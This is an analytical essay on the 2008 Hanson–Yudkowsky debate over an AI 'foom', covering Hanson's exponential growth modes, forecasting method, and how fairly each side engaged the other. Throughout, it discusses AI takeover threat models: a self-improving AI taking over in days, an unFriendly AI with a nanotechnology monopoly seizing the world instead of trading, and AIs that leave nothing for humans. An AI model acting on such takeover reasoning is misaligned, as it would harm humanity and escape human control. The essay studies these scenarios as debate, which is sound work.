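Hanson had a positive reason to expect the kind of collective takeoff that Yudkowsky ruled out. For most of history world output has grown at a fairly steady rate, but on rare occasions it has switched to one many times faster. He thought machine intelligence would probably bring the next switch, and that the earlier ones were the best guide to it. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI was too new for such comparisons to help much. The two men soon moved from growth rates to the more general question of how to reason about an event with no close precedent.

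### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from estimates of total world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Because nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, De Long inferred it from population, assuming that people once lived close to subsistence, so higher output meant a larger population. Hanson replaced the oldest estimates with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

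He fitted these points with a few exponential curves, one for each *growth mode*, a long period in which output doubles at regular intervals. His preferred version has three modes (hunting, farming and industry) and an adjustable parameter for how abruptly each mode gives way to the next. He also listed a possible earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains since about 550 million years ago, though he noted that brain size is not obviously comparable to output. His June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gave engineers a simpler account with rounder numbers.

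| Growth mode | Doubling time, 1998 paper | Speedup over previous mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speedup over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | about 15 years | about 60 times |
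| Next mode (projected) | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 144 to 246 times | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The figures for industry differ because Hanson's preferred model treats the Industrial Revolution as unfinished. In that model, the new part of the economy doubles every 6.3 years but does not overtake the older part until 2020. Meanwhile, the two parts combined double about every fifteen years.

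To project the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. In the paper he divided 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three speedups and got results between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The arithmetic in the magazine article is not quite right. Dividing a doubling time of fifteen years by 60 to 250 gives three months to three weeks, not a month to a week. Starting from 6.3 years gives about five weeks to nine days, which is close to the published range, so Hanson may have mixed his two figures for industry. The error hardly matters to his case, since either range would mean an upheaval, but he used the faster figures in the debate.

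He was vaguer about the date. In the article he counted about nine doublings of the hunting economy, seven of the farming economy and ten so far of the industrial one. If modes last for similar numbers of doublings, the next mode is already due. If the industrial mode lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the change comes around 2075. Even if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, within three years of the first clear signs output would be doubling every year, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

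Hanson also explained why machines might cause the jump. Most inventions improve one small part of the economy and soon reach diminishing returns. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a replacement for human labor would affect nearly everything. Factories could make machine workers much faster than parents can raise human ones. Computer prices would keep falling faster than the economy grew, and a bigger economy would spend more on improving computers. None of this requires a machine smarter than a person, and Hanson wrote that his forecast did not depend on how fast machines became more intelligent.

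### How much a few jumps can show

The data on world output show only two jumps, one into farming and one into industry. Including the growth of animal brains adds a third, but only if one accepts a change in what is being measured partway through the series.

With so few past jumps to go on, the same two million years of history can yield a doubling time of ten days or four years, depending largely on whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one jump or two. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fitted the data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. But this split the Industrial Revolution in two, with a mode in between that doubled every 58 years and that he found hard to interpret. The two halves are much smaller jumps, of about 15 times and 4 times. If the next jump is like one of them, the economy will double every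 year or every four years, not every few weeks. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early online announcement of the idea, gave a range of one month to four years.

Hanson preferred the model with the narrow range, although it had done worse on the one forecasting test he reported. Using only the data up to 1900, the four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it had the industrial mode fully arriving too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time held up much better, at 6.4 years from the data up to 1900 and 6.3 from all the data. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a future doubling time of days.

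Hanson's method does better when tested on an earlier period. Someone in 1700 who knew that farming had sped up growth about 250-fold could have divided farming's doubling time of 900 years by 250 and predicted a new doubling time of 3.6 years. The actual figure was about fifteen years. The prediction would have been off by a factor of four, but far closer than one made by extending the existing trend.

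Some researchers saw this history as one accelerating curve, with no separate steps. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, argued that population and output had both grown faster than exponentially for most of the record, which means a p above 1 in the equation dy/dt = 0.1y<sup>p</sup>. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this type and found an average error of 10%, with output becoming infinite in 2004. His own models had eight adjustable numbers and the simple curve only two or three, so they were bound to fit better. Still, 2004 had passed by the time of the debate, and growth had been roughly steady since 1950. The accelerating curve would have suited Yudkowsky in one respect, because it implies that explosive feedback operated for thousands of years before anyone built a computer, but that explosion would have been spread across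 the whole world.

### Trends and the causes behind them

Yudkowsky's objection would apply however well the curves fitted. In "The Weak Inside View", on 18 November, he argued that a trend has causes, and that nobody should extend it past a change in those causes without discussing them. He wouldn't have bet against someone who extended Moore's Law from 2008 to 2015, but he objected to the futurist Ray Kurzweil extending it well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the power of a human brain. Moore's Law depends on human engineers thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times as fast took over their work, Yudkowsky saw no reason for chips to keep improving on the old schedule, and he said he would be "downright indignant" if progress got slower.

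He sorted forecasting problems into three kinds, each with its own method:

- **Strong inside view.** Where every part of a problem behaves predictably, a forecaster can calculate the outcome from the parts, even if nothing like it has happened before. Engineers did this for the first moon rocket.
- **Outside view.** Where a case belongs to a large group with similar causes, and people tend to be too optimistic, the forecaster does better to ignore its special features and go by how the other cases turned out.
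- **Weak inside view.** Where the causes themselves are changing, the forecaster has to think through the new causes, and should draw only loose, qualitative conclusions on points where the support is lopsided.

Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in the last group. He thought his theory could support a claim such as "Things should speed up here", but not a claim that some doubling time would fall by half.

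Yudkowsky ended by asking Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials didn't continue. Hanson said he would feel only "one or two bits of surprise", putting the chance of a break at between a quarter and a half. This answer greatly weakens Yudkowsky's warning against treating a trend as a law, since Hanson had never done so. He had told the readers of IEEE Spectrum that they would be fools to expect every pattern to continue, though he thought it just as foolish to ignore them.

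It also means that the growth record can't be why Hanson put the chance of foom below 1%. If the pattern has up to a 50% chance of breaking, he needed some other reason to think it would almost never break in favor of a single AI. Figures for world output can't give him that reason, because they would be the same whether one firm or a million produced everything.

Yudkowsky's method had a similar gap. It let him conclude qualitatively that progress would speed up, but Hanson already expected it to speed up by a factor of a hundred or so. They disagreed about whether one machine would do it alone, and in weeks. Yudkowsky needed more than a general sense of direction to support such specific claims. When Hanson pressed him on 21 November to connect his ideas to some data, he replied that it depended on how much stress he wanted to put on them. He would need a close fit to predict a doubling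 time, but he thought he needed much less to ask whether the curves fell into the "narrow range" that would allow a gentle takeoff. But he would have to know a fair amount about the numbers to know that the range is narrow.

He also wanted to know how often causal reasoning had beaten trends when the two conflicted. He could not think of a historical case, though he allowed that he might just not know enough history. So the weak inside view had no record of success that an observer could check, whereas the growth modes had at least a short one.

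### Hammers

Hanson rejected the choice between "surface" analogies and "inside" views. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", on 19 November, he argued that people always think in abstractions, which leave out some details to bring out others, and that the only question is which abstraction suits the purpose.

Hanson used the example of a hammer. How hard it hits depends on its length, the mass of its head, and how much energy it loses by bending. Its volume and mass matter for carrying it in a toolkit, and its texture and color matter for hanging it on a wall. Comparing a hammer to a mask because they have similar textures and colors is superficial if someone wants to know how heavy his toolkit will be, but useful if he is decorating a room. Whether a feature is deep or shallow therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Hanson claimed that research on innovation and economic growth offered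 suitable abstractions for thinking about machine minds, and that by those abstractions the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar.

Yudkowsky answered in a comment that a new thing can be unlike every earlier thing and still consist of familiar parts. His example was life, which nobody could have predicted by comparing it with earlier events, though someone could in principle have predicted it by modeling the atoms. Hanson asked whether he had completely failed to communicate, since he had just listed a dozen ways of thinking about hammers that were neither analogies nor causal models, and Yudkowsky had repeated his original point.

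The next day, Yudkowsky (2008) responded to the hammer example in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He argued that anyone who lists volume and mass as the things that matter for carrying a hammer has already pictured packing one. If somebody then mentions a thin pin ten feet long, that person will add shape to the list at once, because they can see why the pin would be a nuisance. People therefore reason about causes first and use that reasoning to choose the abstraction. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson had examined the hammer directly in all his examples, but had drawn conclusions about AI by grouping it with farming and industry. To apply the word "singularity" to all of them, Yudkowsky wrote, was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

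That was Yudkowsky's best point about method, and Hanson's own figures support it. The forecast of a week to a month follows almost entirely from two grouping decisions, treating machine intelligence as the next member of the series and counting the Industrial Revolution once. But the same complaint applies to Yudkowsky. A reader called Ian C. remarked in the thread that Hanson's idea of a singularity might be very broad, but so was Yudkowsky's idea of an "optimization process". That idea covers natural selection, human thought and AI, and much of the case for foom consists of comparisons among them.

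Hanson replied that he was relying on the economic growth literature, not on "some arbitrary list of prior events". He described foom in economic terms as a sudden speedup, caused by a wider feedback channel, in a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge. He wrote that thousands of researchers had vetted abstractions for such systems over decades.

This is a better defense than the hammer, because it identifies something AI and economies might have in common. It doesn't cover the growth modes, though. Economists had spent decades on theories of growth, but Hanson wrote in 1998 that, to his knowledge, nobody before him had formally modeled human history as a sequence of exponential modes. So the idea behind his most striking number was about as much his own invention as "optimization" was Yudkowsky's.

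### Test near, apply far

On 3 December, in "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson turned his preference into a rule. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, would work for the distant future. He said they would, but that anyone who doubted the markets should compare them with other forecasting methods on many similar questions with answers due soon. He applied the same rule to physics. If someone explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter, physicists should ask where they could find or make some of it nearby.

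His reasoning comes to this:

1. It is very easy to invent new theories and abstractions, and few of them are any use.
2. An abstraction therefore deserves trust only once people have found that it gives insights they could not easily get from others.
3. People can do that best on subjects close at hand, where they know a lot and have many cases to compare.
4. On remote subjects they know too little to tell a good new abstraction from a bad one.
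5. So on remote subjects they should rely on abstractions that have already worked on near ones.

Yudkowsky didn't seriously dispute the first premise, and the next three are reasonable. But the conclusion also requires that theories that work on familiar cases will work on unfamiliar ones. They often do, which is why astronomers can apply laboratory physics to stars. They fail when the causes are different, as Yudkowsky had been arguing about Moore's Law. Hanson's rule is good advice about where to begin, but it doesn't settle how confident anyone should be after following it.

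Yudkowsky tried the rule on the arrival of human intelligence. He asked how Hanson would have handled that event "using only abstractions that could have been tested before human intelligence showed up."

An observer three million years ago who had studied the whole history of life would have had good, well-tested ideas about how populations grow, how predators and prey limit each other's numbers, and how slowly bodies change. None of them would have led her to expect that one line of apes would cover the planet with cities and leave it in rockets. If she had followed the rule, she would have given that outcome a negligible chance. The example is especially awkward for Hanson because the arrival of humans is one of the transitions in his own series.

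He replied that it was very hard to say what experience and evidence such creatures would have had near them, and so whether they could have formed good abstractions from it. He wrote that some "may well not have had enough to do a decent job".

This answer was direct and conceded a good deal, because a careful person could follow the rule and still miss the sort of event they were arguing about. Hanson could have added that no other method would have done better, which Yudkowsky had practically admitted two weeks before. In "The First World Takeover," Yudkowsky had described the first self-replicating molecule as a break that no trend could have revealed, so an observer would have needed to reason about causes. But he doubted that he would have managed this himself. If he had been watching as a disembodied spirit, he wrote, he might have expected the molecule to spread no farther than the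 walls of its tidal pool.

So neither method passes the test, and the example mainly bears on how confident a forecaster should be. If the best available ideas would have missed both the origin of life and the rise of humans, then the absence of a tested theory that predicts foom is weak evidence that it won't happen, and much too weak to justify odds of a hundred to one against it. The example also doesn't help anyone choose which unprecedented event to expect, because for every untested idea that would have been right about humans, there must have been a vast number that would have been wrong about something else.

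Yudkowsky also asked whether anyone could have profited from the financial crisis by following Hanson's advice. He called the crisis a "cute little 'black swan'", meaning an event that earlier experience gave no reason to expect. Hanson did not respond to this point, though he could easily have done so. Property booms had collapsed many times before, so someone relying only on well-tested ideas could have seen the danger.

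### The exchange over Hanson's growth model

Yudkowsky attacked the notion of a tested abstraction more directly on 4 December, in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He argued that several abstractions usually fit the same data but give different predictions about the future. Moore's Law, for example, could reflect the passing of time, growing investment in factories, or the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three explanations fit the record, but their predictions diverge once the researchers themselves run on the newest chips.

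His other example came from Hanson's own subject. Theories of *endogenous growth* are attempts to explain technical progress from within the economy instead of taking it as given. Readers had pointed Yudkowsky to this literature, where he found a well-known theory in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. With N ideas taken three at a time, there are N!/(3!(N−3)!) combinations, or 161,700 for a hundred ideas. The theory uses only one consequence of this, that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Historical data could support that consequence without showing whether ideas really arise from combinations. Yudkowsky thought anyone who tried to build an AI on that basis would quickly discover that ideas don't arise that way.

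Hanson asked whether he was supposed to conclude that the whole field was useless or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. Yudkowsky said that growth theory might be fine for its own purposes, but that Hanson ought to criticize his own abstractions as hard as other people's. Hanson answered that hundreds of researchers had worked full-time for decades on the ideas he used, while Yudkowsky was asking people to believe his own new theories. He added that an unvetted abstraction did not become trustworthy "just because it would be convenient to trust" it.

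Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's Law would have continued just as it did if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He also asked which vetted abstractions Hanson was using to answer that question. Hanson referred him to a 1998 manuscript, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he described as an early, crude attempt of a promising kind.

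In the manuscript, Hanson takes a textbook model in which output depends on labor, computers and other capital, and lets machines do people's jobs once the machines are cheap enough. With cautious numbers, world output doubles every 16 years before this change and every 18 months after it, which is a huge speedup but far short of doubling every month. In most of the manuscript, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing else in the model affects. Hanson chose this so that nobody could blame the dramatic results on peculiar assumptions.

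Yudkowsky read the manuscript during the exchange and raised two objections. First, as far as he could tell, Hanson never mentioned minds faster than human ones. Machine labor only became cheaper, so the model could not be used to answer the question about 1970. Second, he asked what made the model "vetted", and how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it became a new abstraction. If he wrote a model of faster researchers that departed no further from the standard one, would Hanson think it just as good? He asked Hanson to state the criterion explicitly, since otherwise Hanson might be applying it only to models whose conclusions he disagreed with.

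Hanson replied that he had tried the simplest standard model of endogenous growth, "learning by doing", in which productivity rises with practice. He defended leaving out speed as normal in economics. Economists begin with a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. A model that includes only speed implicitly holds the rest constant.

In the book, this reply seems to ignore the request for a criterion, but the book omits the original comment's opening paragraph, which Hanson addressed to another reader, Steve. There he explained that vetting is a matter of degree, and so is the distance between a new application and the cases on which people tested the idea. He saw no sharp line and didn't rule out using unvetted ideas, but he wanted people's confidence to reflect these differences. This standard is sensible but too loose to show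 that his model met it and a model of faster researchers would not.

Yudkowsky also objected to treating labor as a single quantity. He wrote that nine women can't have a baby in a month, and that a hundred times as many people don't achieve what the same people would in a hundred times as many years, because in science each generation of ideas builds on the last. If new chips are a hundred times as fast, he argued, their owner can run a hundred times as many researchers, the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or some mixture. She will pick whichever gives the quickest progress, so the effect must be at least as great as speeding up time a hundredfold. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat research differently, with its own function for the speed of the workers.

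Yudkowsky was right about speed. Treating labor as a single quantity works well enough when all workers think at about the same rate, but it hides the difference he had asked about. His hundredfold figure covers only thinking, so an experiment that takes a month in a chip factory would still take a month. He had also shown that "vetted" described Hanson's tools better than the model Hanson built with them. Hanson says in the manuscript that he applies standard tools to "a non-standard economic assumption", and nobody had tested that combination.

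Both men passed over the most interesting result in the manuscript. It comes in the short passage on learning by doing, which Yudkowsky overlooked when he described the technology as simply given, and which Hanson cited without mentioning what he had found there. The formula for steady growth can be written as

growth of output = (share of output paid to human labor × population growth) / (1 − F)

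where F measures how strongly growth feeds back into itself, through investment, through practice that improves technology in general, and through practice that makes computers cheaper. With Hanson's numbers F is about 0.91, and output doubles every 16 years. If computers take over a little human work, so that the human share falls from 25% of output to 24.1%, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 24%, F reaches 1.003. No steady rate is then possible, and growth keeps accelerating.

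F plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, and here a change of one percentage point takes F past 1. Standard growth theory therefore did not rule out an explosion. Hanson set this result aside "to remain conservative" and went back to assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

The result is far too sensitive to the learning rates to use as a forecast. Hanson chose those rates to reproduce the 16-year doubling, and the model goes from there to endless acceleration over a single percentage point, so slightly different rates would give quite different answers. But Yudkowsky could have used the result to argue for "fast" from the kind of theory Hanson trusted. He would still have needed another argument for "local", because the model contains one world economy and no separate projects within it.

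## What serious engagement with a critic requires, and how each man did

By early December 2008 each man thought the other was avoiding some of his questions. Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to say what made a model "vetted", and Hanson was still waiting to hear why one project's gains would not spread to everyone else. Judging these complaints takes a standard that doesn't depend on who was right about AI. Six questions will do, and a reader can check the answers against the dated posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky:

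1. Does he restate his opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts?
2. Does he answer the objection that would hurt his case most, or only the easier ones?
3. Does he find the premise that divides them?
4. Does he concede points and correct what he wrote?
5. Does he say what would change his mind?
6. Does he describe his opponent and his opponent's plans fairly?

People who study argument have long recommended such tests. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed that each side first state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, and then say where that case holds. The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up rules that require people to defend their claims when asked and forbid them to attack positions the other side hasn't taken. In March 2008 the programmer and essayist Paul Graham ranked ways of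 disagreeing and put refuting the opponent's central point at the top.

The two men held themselves to similar standards. Hanson ended his first November summary of foom by asking Yudkowsky whether the summary was close enough to be worth answering. Yudkowsky wrote that people deserve blame only for failing to change their minds as evidence comes in, not for having feelings about a question.

Engagement is different from both politeness and length. Yudkowsky made one of his angriest remarks in the middle of a careful, point-by-point reply. Hanson complained to Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts on brain emulation, that he couldn't win a contest in which every comment drew a reply several times as long, until whoever had written the most could boast that most of his points had gone unanswered. Yudkowsky saw the same danger, and in one of his own long comments he asked readers not to hold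 it against Hanson if he didn't reply to every line.

Winning over an audience also doesn't prove much. At the 2011 Jane Street debate, the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson said the result probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

The duty to set out an argument fell mainly on Yudkowsky, because he was proposing a claim that Hanson doubted. In a blog post about the book, Haggstrom (2013) described its core topic as the likelihood of the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky had outlined. Hanson could not answer the case for that explosion until Yudkowsky had made it.

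### Putting the other man's view into words

Hanson first tried to restate Yudkowsky's view on 23 June. He quoted several of Yudkowsky's sentences, named the view "meta-level determinism", and ranked three kinds of change by how much they should speed up growth. In his account of the view, a new kind of optimizer, such as the human brain, ranked above an improvement to how an existing optimizer works, which ranked above an ordinary invention that leads to others. Yudkowsky said he felt "a bit overinterpreted", and in November he wrote that his view was not that simple.

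Hanson's restatement failed, but he had an excuse. Yudkowsky had written that when a change reaches the improver, "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson quoted that sentence and asked if Yudkowsky really hadn't meant that such changes tend to cause the speedups in history.

He tried again soon after 18 November in "AI Go Foom", this time giving the argument in three steps. First, a machine can rewrite all its own code and redesign its hardware, whereas people change themselves mostly by thinking new thoughts. Second, a mind that works on improving itself gets better at it as it gets smarter. Third, whichever system grows faster wins in the end, however far behind it starts, so with a large enough advantage a single computer could take over in days.

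Yudkowsky neither accepted nor rejected Hanson's summary. He offered his own version in a comment, condensing his claim that progress with feedback is flat below some threshold and explosive above it. He said twice that he had been rushed and that it might not make sense. His version did include the threshold, which Hanson had left out. Hanson's third step is true of any two things growing at different rates, even if one needs a thousand years to overtake the other. But Hanson had asked for a better summary if his own would not do, and he got a hurried comment and the promise of a later post.

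They did better on 27 November with a smaller question. Yudkowsky had imagined a world that already has advanced nanotechnology, where teams race to build brain emulations and one succeeds a day before its rivals. Hanson restated the scenario as depending on how fast that team could manufacture more computers, and asked, "Do I understand you right?" Yudkowsky said that it depended on how much computing material the team already had. They cleared this up in two short comments, and neither man had to guess what the other thought.

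Hanson's fullest attempt to restate Yudkowsky's position was "Stuck In Throat", dated 30 November in the book. He now included Yudkowsky's belief that everything depends on the AI's starting design, and that a good design would come from deep mathematical insight. He also explained why Yudkowsky cared so much about goals: an AI's behavior while weak reveals little about what it will want once strong, so if nobody can stop other projects, the only sensible course is to be first with an AI whose goals are known and good. Hanson said he didn't disagree with this last part, given the rest.

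The book prints no reply under that post. The next day Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson objected to the "local" part of foom, though Hanson had just listed foom's speed as the hardest thing to believe. Yudkowsky may have written this before he read the summary. They still misunderstood each other on 10 December, when Hanson gave a figure of twenty orders of magnitude, which Yudkowsky rejected.

Yudkowsky tried to restate Hanson's views much less often. On 23 November, in "Surprised by Brains", he wrote a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who are watching the first humans. The Skeptic insists that humans will never leave chimpanzees behind. He cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything, and concludes that humans will trade ideas with chimpanzees.

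Hanson had explained the day before the dialogue why he didn't believe this. In "Emulations Go Foom" he argued that humans got so far ahead of other animals because innovations don't pass easily between species. Under the dialogue, he repeated that useful genes don't cross between species but people can copy each other's ideas, and asked what would stop AIs from doing the same. Yudkowsky had given his Skeptic a weaker argument than the one Hanson had already published.

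Yudkowsky was more careful on 3 December, when he warned that his version of Hanson's economy of specialized AIs might be a straw man. The warning was honest, but it also shows that after three weeks of daily argument he wasn't sure what Hanson believed. Hanson never wrote a summary of Yudkowsky's position that Yudkowsky accepted, but he kept writing new ones and asking whether they were right. Yudkowsky rarely summarized Hanson's position or asked whether he had understood it.

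### Waiting for the core argument

Hanson pointed to the gap at the very beginning, on 23 June, when he remarked that Yudkowsky had described a theory of growth rates but had "as yet said nothing" about how far ahead of everyone else the leaders would get. Yudkowsky had mentioned in his post that a self-improving AI would not be bound to cooperate with a society of equals, but he had called this a separate topic.

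It stayed separate for five months. Between 18 and 30 November, Hanson asked Yudkowsky for his main argument at least eight times, in posts and comments. On the 21st, Hanson suggested that if Yudkowsky was still laying out his views "tutorial-style", they pause until he felt ready.

Yudkowsky defended his approach the same day, saying he preferred to go through a subject systematically, resolving each possible point of disagreement as he came to it. Hanson seemed to want to start from the disagreement and work back to its causes, which Yudkowsky thought would tempt them both to invent reasons for what they already believed. The day before, Yudkowsky had argued that when two people who respect each other's reasoning keep disagreeing, the cause is probably an intuition that is hard to put into words, so he was looking for the sources of their different intuitions.

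Hanson replied that when he goes to a talk, he waits for the speaker's main point and then challenges only the claims that matter to it. This saves a lot of time, because most of what people say does not matter to their main point.

The posts give each man some support. Yudkowsky spent a long post on the origin of life to see whether they differed about the past. Hanson replied that he couldn't imagine Yudkowsky really thought they disagreed about anything important in it, so the post covered ground they already shared. But when Yudkowsky listed "recursivity" on 16 November among the things that decide how far a leader gets ahead, Hanson wasn't sure he understood the word. They were still arguing about it in December, so that idea, at least, needed the groundwork.

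On 18 November, Yudkowsky could have stated exactly what he expected to happen and then defended it step by step, in as many posts as he needed. When he finally stated it on 1 December, he did so in one paragraph.

Yudkowsky's least convincing excuse came on 27 November. Hanson responded to the post on nanotechnology by asking whether this was at last the heart of the argument or whether there were "yet more layers to this onion". Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know what the heart of his argument was from Hanson's point of view. But Hanson had told him four days earlier, when he asked why, in a society like ours with one or more AIs in it, one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others, and why it would go to war when it could trade. Hanson had called this "the key point on which we've been waiting for you to clearly argue".

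Yudkowsky then gave what he called a quick preview, his first direct answer to the question from June:

- An AI's improvements would feed back into its own development faster than improvements in nanotechnology would, and there was idle computing power for it to take up.
- Insight would matter more, so the gaps between projects would probably be larger.
- AIs with different designs would find it hard to use each other's improvements.
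- Human brains could not use those improvements at all without very advanced technology.
- Even if many AIs kept pace and traded with one another, they might reach a compromise among themselves and leave nothing for people.

In Yudkowsky's account of who would end up in control, Hanson found the idea of a single winner hardest to accept. But Yudkowsky also thought a trading economy of AIs could be just as fatal to humans as one AI alone, so the danger did not depend entirely on there being a single winner. This last point deserved more attention than it got.

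Hanson also approached his subject indirectly. He opened in November with an imaginary tool company and the history of Engelbart's laboratory, and didn't mention AI until his third post. But by 22 November he had published his points of agreement, his odds and a long description of the future he expected, so critics had a clear position to respond to.

The delay also did some damage, because Hanson had to write about something in the meantime. One of his posts started their worst quarrel. He told Yudkowsky that in it he was setting the stage while he waited to hear the core argument.

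### "Total war" and the line of retreat

In "Total Tech Wars", on 29 November, Hanson argued that people can treat any conflict as a total war. If they believe the other side will accept nothing short of complete victory, they stop cooperating, suppress dissent at home and put everything into winning. The other side then has to do the same, which makes the belief true. Hanson had in mind Yudkowsky's scenario of a race for emulations and a comment by Shulman, who expected governments to seize any firm about to produce them. He accepted that a big new technology could set off such a war but asked people not to encourage one with careless talk.

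Yudkowsky objected that he would never have used so inflammatory a phrase. His own term was "winner-take-all", which need not involve any fighting. He then sorted technologies into three classes:

- Progress is smooth, and nobody can take over even if the competitors share nothing.
- Progress is steep, and one competitor can pull ahead of the rest, but only if they stop sharing.
- Progress has cliffs, and one competitor may be able to take over even if all of them shared everything up to the last discovery.

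The expectation of war can bring one about only on steep ground. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably the steep kind and AI the kind with cliffs. This was a good reply because he accepted the effect Hanson was worried about, said when it would occur, and reduced their disagreement to which class AI belongs in. Hanson answered that an argument along these lines might succeed, but that he hadn't seen it yet.

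In the same thread, Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson agreed that an unFriendly AI with a monopoly on nanotechnology would take over the world instead of trading with it. He put the payoffs at 1,000 for taking over and 10 for trading. He then asked if this was something "true but forbidden to speak". That was unfair, because Hanson had asked for care, not silence.

Hanson's reply wasn't entirely direct either. He said yes, if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, and complained that Yudkowsky had never defined the word. But Yudkowsky had already explained on 16 November that it referred to an AI's goals. An AI could want the world's atoms for its own purposes without thinking it was at war.

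The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether he had a *line of retreat*, meaning a plan, made in advance, for what to do if an unwelcome claim proved true. Someone with such a plan is less afraid of the claim and can look at the evidence more calmly. Yudkowsky's own plan, if minds turned out unable to improve themselves fast enough to take over, was to try to get emulated people to set up a constitutional order under majority control. He suspected that Hanson might not have a plan, perhaps because Hanson thought no superintelligence could be benevolent.

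Hanson said he was "certainly not" assuming that. His plan, if he knew he was in a total war, was to fight so that he won or, failing that, so that whoever most shared his values did. Yudkowsky did not consider this a plan. He compared it to the answer of a believer who, when asked how he would live if there were no God, says he would try to ignore the void in his heart. Yudkowsky asked Hanson for even one line about how to avoid disaster, such as regulations to slow AI down.

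Hanson then wrote that, given those assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, and that he had tried to make this clear in "Stuck In Throat", as he had. So Hanson did have a line of retreat, which was to adopt Yudkowsky's own plan.

In the same comment, though, Hanson wrote that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded to him like a declaration of total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky answered the definition of total war in Hanson's post clause by clause. He said that he did not think the world was set on defeating him, that he cooperated with it whenever he went to the supermarket, and that he favored both luxury and dissent. He also argued that a project that had "yet to stab a single person in the throat" did not fit the description.

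Hanson answered that he wasn't very interested in which English words fit best. He wrote that a human who steps on an ant may hardly be trying, but an aware ant might well call it total war. He added that the human is in trouble if he has badly underestimated what the ant can do in return.

Yudkowsky was right about the phrase. Hanson had defined it in one post, applied it the next day to something outside the definition, and no longer showed interest in definitions when Yudkowsky held him to his own. But Hanson's warning didn't depend on the phrase. If AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that announce a plan for an AI to do so could provoke a serious conflict for nothing. Yudkowsky did not answer that in the printed thread.

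### Links and one-line replies

On 25 November Yudkowsky answered about Lenat and Cyc by listing the titles of five posts. This was an evasion, but Hanson treated it as an argument. He went through the posts, set out their main points in "I Heart Cyc" on 1 December, and said he doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of them. Yudkowsky argued the case only after that, proposing that someone replace the English words in Cyc with meaningless labels and see what the program could still do. This was a real argument, but he should have made it six days earlier instead of leaving Hanson to extract one from the posts.

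Hanson's evasions were shorter. On 22 November Yudkowsky suggested that whoever had the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research, and so keep pulling ahead. Hanson told him to "review the concept of opportunity cost", said it was past midnight, and went to bed. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see the connection "even after being told".

Hanson explained his objection later in the thread. A firm that uses its own emulations for research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out, so using them costs the firm their market price, however little it spent making them. This is a serious objection, and it was short enough to include in his first reply.

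Yudkowsky had described a scenario in which an AI orders proteins by post. On 2 December Hanson replied that taking over the world might require more than a few proteins. Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, are general-purpose factories and can copy themselves. Hanson said he was only drawing attention to how much intelligence the scenario assumed. Many readers must have felt the same, but his reply wasn't an argument.

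The table gives ten challenges and what became of them. The book omits many comments, so a missing reply may be the editors' doing.

| Date | Who asked | What he asked | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Hanson | If changes to the improver did not cause past speedups, why expect one to cause the next? | Nothing printed in June; on 21 November, a post arguing that such changes are too rare to account for most of the record |
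| 23 June | Hanson | What does the theory imply about how far ahead the leaders would get? | A preview on 27 November and a post on 3 December |
| 15 November | Hanson | Why should a team of AIs succeed where Engelbart's team failed? | A full post on 26 November |
| 22 November | Yudkowsky | Won't whoever has the cheapest emulations get the cheapest research? | Advice to review opportunity cost, with the reason later in the thread |
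| 24 November | Yudkowsky | What have economists learned about where discoveries come from? | The names of two fields and two papers |
| 24 November | Shulman | How likely is a secret government project with a six-month lead to take control of the world? | No number; Hanson said Shulman had to argue for his model first |
| 25 November | Hanson | What is wrong with Lenat's explanation of why Eurisko stalled? | Five titles; an argument on 1 December |
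| 29 November | Yudkowsky | Would an unFriendly AI that alone had nanotechnology take over? | Yes, on a definition of "unfriendly" that Yudkowsky did not use |
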